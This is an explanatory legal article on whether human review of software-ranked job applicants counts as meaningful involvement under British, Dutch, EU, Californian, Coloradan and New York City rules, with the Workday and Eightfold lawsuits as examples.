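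The authority that imposed the fine treated even temporary suspensions as significant automated decisions, so the timing of a human review matters. A later check on whether to make a suspension permanent doesn't restore the income a driver has already lost. Recruitment software can create the same problem if it places low-ranked applicants "on hold" until a manager has time for them. If the manager fills all five interview places in the meantime, the applicants on hold have in effect been rejected.

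### Red, amber and green applicants

The ICO's recruitment report applies these ideas to hiring. The regulator held voluntary talks with employers from March 2025 to January 2026 (Inside Privacy, 2026). Employers generally said that hiring managers had to review applicants' scores, usually on a dashboard, and select people for the next stage by hand. They argued that this made the process human.

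Employers couldn't consistently show the ICO how they kept managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. The ICO also frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. It doesn't report how many employers this applied to, and employers who volunteer to discuss their hiring with a regulator may be more careful than average. The ICO's talks with employers therefore show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

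In the report's main case study, software marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open everyone's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classifies the red rejections as rubber-stamping and therefore as solely automated decisions.

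The manager in this example has authority, information and training, and a person looks at each red candidate before the rejection, so only real consideration is missing. The training doesn't make the involvement meaningful, because the manager doesn't follow it. The emphasis here differs from that of the 2025 Austrian judgment on the AMS algorithm, in which the court relied on rules, training and controls.

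The table applies the case study to 400 applicants, with invented numbers.

| Colour | Applicants | What the manager does | Human decisions | Automated decisions |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Green | 40 | Reads every application for three minutes | 40 | 0 |
| Amber | 110 | Reads 30 for three minutes each and rejects the rest unopened | 30 | 80 |
| Red | 250 | Glances at each for two seconds, then rejects | 0 | 250 |
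| Total | 400 | Works for about 3 hours 40 minutes | 70 | 330 |

The manager worked for several hours and looked at 320 of the 400 people, yet more than four in five decisions are automated. The ICO doesn't classify the amber candidates, but its reasoning applies to the 80 whom nobody considered.

In a contrasting example from the report, an AI tool analyses candidates' answers to interview questions and ranks the candidates by suitability. A recruiter then reviews all the scores, profiles and answers, assesses the tool's recommendations using other material such as CVs, and decides whether each candidate progresses. The ICO considers this meaningful human involvement. A ranking therefore doesn't make a decision automated if the recruiter considers every candidate in it.

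A candidate's position on the shortlist may influence the result even when a recruiter weighs up each case. The ICO's example counts as meaningful involvement because the recruiter did weigh up each case, whether or not the order had an effect. Article 22A's instruction about profiling gives a court some room to consider that influence, but doesn't specify how much is too much.

The regulator acknowledges that one recruitment process can include both automated decisions and decisions with meaningful human involvement. In the original example, applicant 212 can therefore demand a human review, but the applicant in 15th place, who has already had one, cannot.

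An employer has to tell applicants about automated decisions, but it can't know when they apply who will reach the top 20. The simplest answer is to inform all 400 and offer the safeguards to everyone it rejects. Similarly, the ICO's draft guidance recommends that an organisation apply the safeguards to everyone if it can't reliably tell which people a decision will affect significantly.

### Spot checks, system design and data entry

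The ICO's draft guidance requires the reviewer to apply its criteria every time they make a decision about a person. It therefore rules out three less demanding kinds of involvement that an employer might rely on.

An employer might have a manager open a random 20 of the 380 low-ranked files. If the manager finds that the software misread several CVs, the employer can correct the fault. But nobody considers the other 360 rejections. The ICO concludes that ad hoc spot checks aren't sufficient, because they leave some decisions unchecked.

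The ICO also doesn't count the work of the specialists who designed the scoring or the manager who chose the weights as meaningful involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. The exception is when the software only applies a simple rule, such as rejecting anyone without a driving licence. In that case, the ICO regards the person who set the rule as having made the decision.

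Entering data doesn't count as meaningful human involvement if the system then makes the decision. This seems right for a clerk who only copies an applicant's answers into a scoring tool. It is less clear for someone who has to interpret the answers, such as an adviser who interviews a job-seeker and chooses how to rate their motivation, because that person has some control over the result.

All of this comes from guidance that was still a draft in June. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to the ICO (2026), and the guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, which was unfinished in August. Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026) reported that regulations requiring the regulator to write that code came into force on 12 May. The code will carry more legal weight than guidance because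 courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). Until the code is finished, employers have the wording of Article 22A and a fairly clear indication of how the regulator reads it.

### The Dutch guidance and the problem of selection

The Dutch authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The consultation draft has four headings: the human, technology and design, process, and governance. It covers automation bias and algorithm aversion, and has separate parts on the order in which assessors see data, their routine and their workload. An organisation that meets the ICO's criteria on paper could still find among these topics a reason why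 its reviewers follow the software.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens expects that an organisation can generally arrange meaningful intervention well when a system follows fixed rules, because the assessor can trace the result. Machine learning makes this harder. The authority also notes that assessors have their own biases and may struggle to consider many factors at once. It suggests leaving some factors to the algorithm, such as a minimum number of years of experience, but generally wants a human perspective on others, such as the quality of writing in a cover letter.

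Earlier advice from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) on risk selection seems at first to help employers. Public bodies often use software to pick out cases for inspection, such as benefit claims that look unusual. The regulator advised that they may do this without a specific law if they have first investigated and dealt with the risk of discrimination, and if a person then meaningfully reviews the selected cases. A government letter to the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, specifies that any consequences for the person concerned may follow only after that review.

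A ranked shortlist doesn't meet the Dutch condition, although an employer might claim the same treatment because it is also an automated selection followed by human review. A benefit claimant whom the software doesn't select for inspection normally keeps the benefit, while a job applicant whom it doesn't select is no longer considered. Review therefore protects everyone whom a risk selection might harm, but on a shortlist it reaches only the 20 people who have already benefited from the software's choice, and the other 380 are rejected without it.

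### The EU AI Act's separate approach

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates hiring software whether or not the final decision counts as automated. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended for recruitment or selection, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The Act exempts some listed systems that don't materially influence a decision, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but it doesn't exempt systems that profile people. Software that scores applicants for suitability profiles them, so its supplier can't avoid the high-risk rules by calling it decision support.

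Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly where the system gives recommendations for a person to decide on. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens quotes the article's broader aim of preventing or minimising risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. California's regulations combine similar elements in a three-part test of human involvement.

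A system can meet Article 14 of the AI Act and still make automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. A supplier can build a screen that explains every score, warns about automation bias and lets the manager open all 400 files. If the manager opens only 20, the other 380 candidates are still rejected automatically. Equally, an employer whose managers read every file carefully is still using a high-risk system under the AI Act.

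If a manager considered the file of an applicant ranked 15th, Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't help that applicant, but the AI Act still provides two rights. Employers have to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists in decisions about them. Someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on the system's output can also ask for an explanation of the role the system played. Both rights apply whether or not the manager was meaningfully involved.

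The Act's rules for high-risk hiring systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest in the AI part of its Digital Omnibus. The later date applies only if the provisional deal of May 2026 on that part has become law.

### If somebody has to read every file, why rank them?

If human involvement is meaningful only when somebody considers each application, employers may reasonably question the point of ranking them. The ICO accepts that employers use these tools to reduce human labour, and says they can let software reject people if they acknowledge that these decisions are automated and apply the safeguards.

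In Britain, reviewing only the rejections that applicants contest can take much less time than full review. Reading the 380 low-ranked applications at three minutes each takes 19 hours. Suppose instead that the employer tells all 380 applicants that software rejected them, and one in 20 asks for a person to look again. A manager who spends 15 minutes on each of those 19 files needs less than five hours. The employer keeps most of the time saved by using the software, and the applicants who ask get a more careful reading than a three-minute review would give them. However, the benefit goes to applicants who are confident enough to complain. The employer also has to keep some interview places open, or the second look can't change anything.

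The objection is stronger in the EU, where an employer that doesn't want to read every file needs one of Article 22's exceptions and can't simply choose automation with safeguards. A ranking still has some use if managers read everything. They can start at the top and invite strong candidates on the first day, although this brings back the position effect for those at the bottom. In Britain, an employer can also set a few firm requirements, such as a licence or a language, and use the software only to apply them. If that cuts 400 applications to 150, reading those 150 takes seven and a half hours. Indirect discrimination remains a risk, because a simple rule can exclude one group far more than another.

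A lottery would also reduce the reading, and it might not count as a decision under the ICO's definition, because drawing names does not evaluate anyone's personal data. An employer that discards 250 applications at random would then have fewer legal obligations than one that discards the 250 with the lowest scores, although the second method probably loses fewer good candidates. This difference can be defended, even if employers find it perverse, because a low score may rest on a misread answer that the applicant could correct if they knew about it. A lottery gives everyone the same chance and involves no judgement that an applicant could show to be wrong.

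## American rules that ask how much the output influenced the decision

In Colorado, a ranking can bring an employer under the state's law on automated decisions even if a manager reads every shortlisted file and makes a real choice. The state's test is how much the software's output influenced the result, whereas the European and British tests depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved. California and New York City also consider the software's role but set higher thresholds. In the hiring example, the ranking probably meets all three American tests because of the 380 applicants whom the manager never saw. The outcome can differ between the tests for the 20 whom the manager considered.

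These rules require employers to give notices, explain rejections, offer a human review or commission an audit, but none of them bans automated hiring decisions. An employer that falls outside the rules avoids this work, so American employers have much the same reason as European ones to describe their software as decision support.

### California's three-part test

California's privacy regulations apply to software that a business uses to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which wrote them, defines substantial replacement as using the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

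1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If the manager reads the 20 files, understands what the scores measure and can pick anyone, the choice among those 20 falls outside the regulations. A manager who takes the top five without opening a file fails the second condition. Nobody analyses anything about the other 380 applicants, so the software has replaced human decision-making in their cases. The regulations concern decisions that provide or deny an opportunity, such as a job, and each applicant is denied one separately. This weakens any argument by the employer that a manager took part in the recruitment round as a whole.

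The agency's earlier draft also covered software that businesses use to "substantially facilitate" a human decision, which meant using the output as a key factor. Its example was a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor in a significant decision. That wording would have covered a ranking that guided the manager's choice among the 20, no matter how carefully the manager read their files. Business groups objected to the draft's breadth, and the agency dropped the phrase in 2025.

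Critics objected that the narrower definition ignores automation bias. A trained manager with full authority can review everything and still rely too much on the score. The agency replied, among other things, that analysing an output requires adequate time. That helps when an employer gives a manager two hours to review 400 applications, but it helps less when reviewers have enough time and trust the software too much.

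The agency also refused to exempt software that recruiters use to search for candidates, so the same test applies to search tools as to any other. A recruiter who searches a database and compares the profiles they read is involved in choosing among those people. It is less clear whether the search "decides" anything about the thousands of people further down the results, since most of them never applied.

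Businesses that use covered software for significant decisions must comply with the regulations from 1 January 2027. They have to notify people beforehand, explain the software's role on request and let people opt out unless an exception applies. Employers don't have to offer the opt-out if they let people appeal to a human. They also don't have to offer it for hiring if they use the software only to assess how well someone would do the job, and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Applicant 212 may therefore get an explanation but no way to keep the software from ranking them. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) adds in *A view from DC* that many systems fall outside the regulations because the underlying privacy law covers only certain businesses.

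### Colorado's test of material influence

Colorado's rules start on the same day but have what Zweifel-Keegan calls "vastly different thresholds". The state passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, describes the new Act as narrower than the old one and focused on transparency and disclosure.

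The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that an organisation uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision, such as whom to select for a job. Material influence has two parts:

1. The output is "a non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning that it is more than trivial.
2. The output affects the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying, or otherwise meaningfully altering how" someone makes the decision.

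"Constraining" describes what the cut-off does to the 380 applicants below it, and "ranking" describes the order in which the manager sees the other 20. The definition doesn't depend on whether the manager had a real choice. The employer can still argue that the ranking wasn't a material influence because it had only a trivial effect or didn't change who got an interview.

The second part is harder to judge for the top 20 than for the rest. Suppose the manager reads all 20 files and rejects the applicant ranked 15th. The ranking affected that outcome if the manager would have invited the same person had they been ranked 2nd. The experiment by Sühr and colleagues suggests that this happens, but nobody can observe it in a single case.

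Colorado's new threshold falls between that of its 2024 law and California's. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, which discusses the proposal behind the Act, explains that the old law covered a system that merely assisted in a decision and could alter it. The new test requires an effect on the outcome. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026), a trade group for technology companies, still considered this "a significantly lower threshold" than California's and asked Colorado to tighten it in comments submitted before the first draft rules.

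### Search tools and tools that only organise information

The Act excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. Software that lists applications by date, or copies everyone's qualifications into a table, should be excluded. But the Act's definition of consequential decisions excludes organising information only if the system produces no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the result. An employer therefore can't avoid the Act just by calling a suitability ranking a way of organising applications.

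Spreadsheets are also outside the Act if they require human analysis and don't use machine learning or large language models. This exclusion addresses the concern that a law on ranked lists would apply to every sorted list in an office. But it could also have the odd result of exempting an employer that uses a spreadsheet to award simple points for degrees and experience, as in the earlier example, and rejects all but the top 20. That depends on how much human analysis the exclusion requires.

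The word "search" also appears in the Act's list of things that aren't consequential decisions, next to advertising, product recommendations and content moderation. That looks like a weak basis for a vendor of recruitment software to argue that its ranked results are exempt. The neighbouring items suggest that legislators were thinking of searches by consumers, and choosing whom to interview from the results is still a decision about selection for employment, even if the search alone isn't. Unlike California's regulator, however, Colorado's legislature didn't expressly answer the argument.

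### Human review after a rejection

Colorado's Act treats "meaningful human review" as a remedy, whereas in Britain meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside the rules on automation. If covered software materially influenced a decision that went against someone, that person can ask the employer for a review and reconsideration, which it must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". Having a person review the case before the rejection doesn't by itself take the employer outside the Act.

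The reviewer must be trained for the task and have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. They must consider the relevant primary evidence available, which for applicant 212 means the application itself and not only a score. They must also know the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data used to produce it and the main factors behind it.

Finally, the reviewer must be someone who "does not default to the system output". Unlike authority or training, this describes how the person behaves. It is hard to judge from one review, and a series of reviews would show more, though a reviewer can agree with the software often without defaulting to it.

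An employer has 30 days after a rejection to explain the role the software played. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, the state's new rules give the employer 45 days to complete a requested review, and AI "may not assist" in it. If the employer uses both periods in full, applicant 212 could wait at least 75 days for a result, by which time the five interviews, and probably the hire, would be long past.

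The applicant also has the right to correct wrong facts that the software used, but not opinions, predictions or scores. For example, the applicant can have the record corrected if the software missed a nursing licence, but only the human review can address an adaptability rating that is too low.

### What a rejected applicant learns

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in draft that August, would require an employer to give the principal reasons for its decision, describe what the software and any human reviewers did, and disclose the score if it was one of the reasons. Citing "internal standards or policies" would not be enough. An employer that couldn't explain how the software influenced the decision would be breaking the rules.

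One of the draft's examples closely resembles a ranked shortlist. An employer uses covered software to select 10 of 87 applicants for interview, drawing on reports from a consumer reporting agency. The employer must notify the other 77, but it can use notices that federal law already requires if it adds the information about the software and the applicants' rights. The draft treats the selection of 10 people as 77 adverse outcomes, which supports counting a shortlist as one decision for each applicant.

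A revised draft in October would have treated a person's final rank or score as personal data that the person could request. Rejected applicants could then have learned where they ranked, which those in Europe often struggle to find out. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, objected that disclosing such outputs could reveal how a proprietary model works. It wanted employers to disclose only the categories of data used to produce them.

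### Presuming that the output mattered

An applicant can rarely prove that a ranking influenced a manager, because the evidence is in the employer's records or the manager's head. The Act allows the state's attorney general to write presumptions about material influence, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed one in August. It would apply if three conditions held:

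1. The software limits the options, sets a threshold or produces a rank, score or similar output about the person.
2. The decision-maker reviews the output, or somebody uses it to screen the information that the decision-maker gets.
3. The output is "consistent with the outcome".

The second condition matters for shortlists because its part about screening extends the presumption to applicants whose files the software kept from the manager. Without that part, an employer could have argued that nobody looked at applicant 212's score. Applicant 212 ranked low, dropped off the screen as a result and was rejected, so all three conditions hold.

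The case of the applicant in 15th place is less clear. With only five interviews available, rejecting that applicant follows the ranking, although it might seem to go against the software because a place in the top 20 favours an interview. The draft didn't explain when a decision is consistent with a rank, as opposed to a yes or no.

The department asked the public to choose between two definitions of a trivial factor and two ways for an employer to rebut the presumption.

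| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When the output is too minor to count | Its effect is only "trifling, trivial, or incidental" | It isn't a substantial factor, for instance because independent factors played a significantly larger role |
| Evidence that can rebut the presumption | The decision-maker recorded a judgement before seeing the output, didn't view it, decided against it, or relied on another documented and consistent factor such as a grade cut-off | Somebody with the necessary authority and knowledge independently reviewed substantial other information, which supported the result |

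Under Standard 1, a ranking could still count even if the manager gave much more weight to the CVs. Under Standard 2, carefully reading the 20 CVs might be enough to take the manager's choices outside the Act. Standard 2 therefore restores some of what the Act took away from employers, because good evidence of human review before the decision can exempt them, though the review doesn't do so automatically. Standard 2 is also close to California's test because it requires the reviewer to have authority and knowledge and to analyze other information.

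Neither version helps the employer much with the 380 applicants. The manager did not independently review their applications, so the evidence described in Standard 2 doesn't exist. Under Standard 1, evidence that a decision-maker "did not view" the output was relevant, and an employer might have tried to use this for applicant 212. That would have been a strange defence, since the software had already used the score to remove the applicant, which is the only reason the manager didn't see it.

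A cut-off can sometimes help the employer. If the employer consistently rejects everyone without a required grade, the grade explains the rejection, not the software's score. A rule that managers see only the top 20 candidates is different, because the software's ranking determines who is in the top 20.

*Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, pointed out that the proposals went well beyond the statute, including on the records employers would need. The department had also asked who should owe the duties when a staffing agency runs the software and an employer relies on the output. The Court of Justice faced a similar division of labour in SCHUFA.

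### Is agreement evidence of influence?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to the presumption as soon as the department proposed it. Its *Comment on Colorado ADMT* argued that Standard 1 could cover almost any output that a reviewer saw and happened to agree with. "Correlation between an ADMT output and a decision does not establish causation," the Chamber wrote.

The October draft adopted Standard 2, which the Chamber supported, but kept the presumption. The Chamber repeated its objection in comments by Crenshaw, arguing that a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion as the software for independent reasons, and that the two will agree more often the more accurate they both are. It concluded that the presumption "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". It also feared that employers would have less reason to provide human review if the state presumed that the software had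 influenced the result anyway.

A correlation between the ranking and the rejections does not show that the ranking caused them. With only five places, even a manager who reads all 400 files and ignores the ranking will reject nearly everyone with a low rank.

But this manager can easily rebut the presumption by producing notes on 400 applications. A manager who read only 20 has no such notes for the rest. The presumption requires the employer to produce evidence, which only the employer has, but it doesn't treat a match as proof. It disadvantages employers whose managers review applications properly but don't record their review.

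The Chamber wanted the department to remove the condition about consistency and make the main test whether evidence of human review showed that other factors played a significantly larger role. Deleting the condition alone would have widened the presumption, because it would then have applied even when the reviewer went against the output. The Chamber also wanted the state to confirm that the rules don't cover software that only applies fixed human criteria, such as an eligibility threshold.

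Consumer groups saw the opposite danger. EPIC, a privacy organisation, submitted comments in October with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. It welcomed the draft rules as a positive step, but its lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of them would let organisations "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. Standard 2 gives some basis for that concern, because an employer can train its managers, give them authority and have them read each shortlisted CV, then argue that a biased ranking influenced the decision much less than the CVs did. But Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals who mostly disregarded an AI's grades still passed on its preference for men.

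The two sides are largely concerned about different applicants. The Chamber is concerned about decisions where a reviewer has studied the applicant's case, as happens with the 20 people on the shortlist. If nobody has studied an applicant's case, the employer can't complain that the presumption mistakes independent judgement for influence.

### The rules Colorado adopted

Staney reports that Colorado's attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. An output that ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the employer reviews it before or during the decision-making process. Staney mentions no requirement that the decision match the output. If the adopted rules dropped that requirement, their presumption is wider than the one the Chamber opposed.

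In a hiring example from the adopted rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The state presumes that the score had a material influence because the manager saw it while deciding. The manager can probably rebut this presumption "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer has no rebuttal.

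In the first example, the manager interviewed everybody, which managers with ranked shortlists seldom do. In the second, the shortlist works as a single suggestion. A manager who reads 20 files and rejects the other 380 unread falls between the two. For the 20, the CVs could count as substantial other information, although the score isn't wholly separate from them because the software derived it from those same CVs. For the 380, the employer is in the same position as in the second example, because nobody looked at anything except the software's output.

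To rebut the presumption, employers can show that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial information, had the expertise and authority to do so, and "had the time reasonably necessary". They can also point to a decision that went against the output. The time requirement matches the California agency's position, and Staney warns recruiters that the state now treats their speed as evidence.

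As Fisher Phillips wrote in a later commentary that Staney quotes, "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

### The xAI lawsuit and enforcement

It is uncertain when Colorado will start to enforce any of this. According to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to challenge the 2024 law, the legislature replaced that law a month later, and enforcement was still suspended in October. On 3 December, Staney reported that a court order still prevented enforcement until two weeks after the judge's ruling in xAI's case, and that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final. The Act's duties still apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

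Once enforcement begins, only the attorney general can bring cases under the Act. Until 2030, an employer will generally get 60 days to correct a violation before facing a case, if the attorney general thinks correction is possible and the violation isn't knowing or repeated. The department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. The Chamber replied that such a promise isn't binding and asked for at least a year to comply.

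An applicant can't sue under the Act but can still sue for discrimination under existing law, as the plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday* has done. Complying with the Act is not a defence to such a claim. The presumption helps establish only that the software is covered, not that a ranking discriminated against anybody.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has had a similar law in force for longer, so there is evidence of what happens when employers judge their own software. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires annual independent audits for bias by race and sex. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the software. The law applies to software whose output employers use to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules recognise three ways of doing this:

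1. The employer relies only on the output and considers nothing else.
2. The output is one of several criteria and has more weight than any other.
3. The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion from other factors, including a person's judgement.

The rules expressly include rankings, and give the example of a list of candidates ordered by how well their cover letters match a job description. The law also treats screening candidates as an employment decision, so an employer that rejects 380 people because of their rank alone is relying only on the output, whatever its manager does with the other 20.

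Employers can avoid the rule more easily when software and people both contribute to the decision. If an AI score and an interviewer's score each count for half of the final mark, the AI score doesn't outweigh the interviewer's, so the second situation doesn't apply. Colorado's August draft, however, gives nearly the same arrangement, also with equal weights, as an example of a covered tool, and the employer must explain the tool's role to a rejected candidate.

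The weights are visible when an employer uses a formula, but a manager who reads a CV with a score beside it doesn't assign percentages to either. The employer has to decide whether the score mattered more than anything else, and it has an obvious interest in concluding that it didn't. The rules contain no presumption like Colorado's that would require the employer to prove that conclusion.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the audit reports and candidate notices that the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices from 13. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such software, or decided that their software didn't substantially assist anyone. The researchers use "null compliance" to describe this situation, in which an outsider can't tell which explanation applies.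 Nearly all the published audits reported that the ratios between different groups' selection rates were above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for acceptable results. Employers with worse results may have been more inclined to decide that the law didn't cover them.

The city hasn't done much to check. The New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement in December 2025 and found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. Candidates can complain only if they know that software ranked them, and an employer outside the law doesn't have to tell them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

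Colorado's presumption should make it harder for an employer to classify its software as unimportant once an investigation begins. But someone first has to discover that the employer uses a ranking. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the Act in its first year, assuming the work would require two-fifths of an additional position.

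## Court cases on discrimination, university admission and sentencing

Courts without a statutory test like Colorado's have also had to judge decisions made by people and software together. In a French case about university admission and a Wisconsin case about sentencing, the courts accepted the use of algorithms largely because a committee or a judge made the final decision. A federal court in California looked instead at what recruitment software did, and let applicants sue the company that supplied it even though employers made the final choices. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

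### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 through software made by Workday, and that every employer turned him down. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

American discrimination law covers employers whether or not they automate their decisions, and defines "employer" to include an employer's agents. Mobley's surviving federal claims concern disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group even if no one intended it. Workday replied that these laws don't apply to a software vendor.

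Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that defence in July 2024 (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). She held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to advance. This applies whether a person or a program does the job. Otherwise, she reasoned, employers could hand their hiring to outside software and leave applicants with little recourse. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice was similarly concerned about a gap in protection.

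Lin also explained the limits of agent liability. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's software allegedly does take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. A vendor whose software only applies an employer's own fixed rule would therefore have a good defence, though the employer would still be liable for the rule.

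At this stage the court had to assume that Mobley's factual claims were true. The night-time rejection made it plausible that software had rejected him, but nobody had proved it.

### What it means to be denied a recommendation

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley's age claim go forward as a collective action, a lawsuit that others in a similar position can choose to join. Workday argued that nobody could belong to the group because its software doesn't recommend anyone and can't reject an applicant without some involvement from the employer. Lin replied in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that taking part in a decision covers more than rejecting people automatically. One Workday feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with the job advert and rates the match for the employer as strong,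 good, fair or low. A "low" rating could count as denying someone a recommendation, even if a recruiter then made the decision.

The order defines a person as having been denied a recommendation if three things are true:

1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result wasn't a recommendation to hire.
3. The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

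Applicant 212 in the hiring example would fit this definition if the employer received the full ranking. They would also fit it if the software showed the employer only the top 20, because withholding an application counts as denying a recommendation under the order. It is less certain whether the applicant in 15th place fits, because the software put them on the shortlist but ranked 14 people higher. Lin left the two sides to work out which ranks or scores count as a recommendation.

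Under her account of the harm, applicants seeking an order to stop the practice need to show only that a discriminatory system kept them from competing on equal terms and that they intend to apply through Workday again, not that they would have got the job. On this view, a biased score can harm the applicant in 15th place even if a manager reads their file carefully. Claims for money may require more, such as proof that the applicant was qualified.

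### The fight over suing as a group

Preliminary certification only allowed the plaintiffs to notify other applicants and invite them to join. More than 15,000 have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group bringing age claims and refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

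Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could assess Workday's role only one job at a time. If Judge Lin agrees, each applicant might have to show how a particular recruiter used their score, and few applicants could find that out or afford to litigate it. In 2025 she thought the main question was whether the system disadvantages older applicants, and that this question was the same however much weight each employer gave the system's results. She must now test that view against the evidence, under a stricter standard.

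Workday also says there is "no evidence" that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of people who joined the case. That is a serious problem for their claims, but applicants can't normally see whether an employer had switched on the AI scoring. In 2025 Workday accepted that it could see which customers had enabled AI features and could look up an applicant's skills-match score with the customer's consent.

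Workday's strongest point may be that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. Most applications fail anyway, so a rejection alone reveals little about the software. To show an effect on older people, the plaintiffs would need to compare outcomes by age, and Workday says the data exchanged in the lawsuit don't include ages.

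Lin had also widened the case in June 2026 by allowing people outside California to bring claims under that state's law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she kept a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in their work history. Workday denies the claims and says its tools make no hiring decisions and use only qualifications.

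| Question in the case | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can a software vendor be liable as an employer's agent? | Yes, Lin ruled in 2024, if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it |
| Is Workday an employment agency? | Lin dismissed this claim, because Mobley didn't allege that Workday finds candidates for employers |
| Did Workday discriminate on purpose? | Lin dismissed this claim but would reconsider it if evidence emerged |
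| Did Workday's AI score or reject these applicants? | Not decided |
| Does the software disadvantage the groups in the lawsuit? | Not decided |
| Can applicants sue together? | Provisionally yes for age, with Workday asking her to reverse that; not decided for the proposed classes |

### Kistler v. Eightfold and match scores as consumer reports

In January 2026 two other applicants, Kistler and Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, which sells software for ranking candidates. They claim in their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports, the legal category that includes credit reports and background checks. The National Law Review points out that their case doesn't depend on showing that the ranking was biased. It also doesn't depend on who made the final choice.

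The plaintiffs describe a "match score" from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5, that Eightfold gives each candidate for a particular job. The software compares the job description with the candidate's profile and rates such things as overlap in skills, career progression and similarity to people who have done the job well. A model trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs then combines these ratings into a prediction. Employers see the candidates in ranked order and, the plaintiffs say, typically review only those near the top. PayPal, one of the employers that Kistler applied to through Eightfold, didn't interview her.

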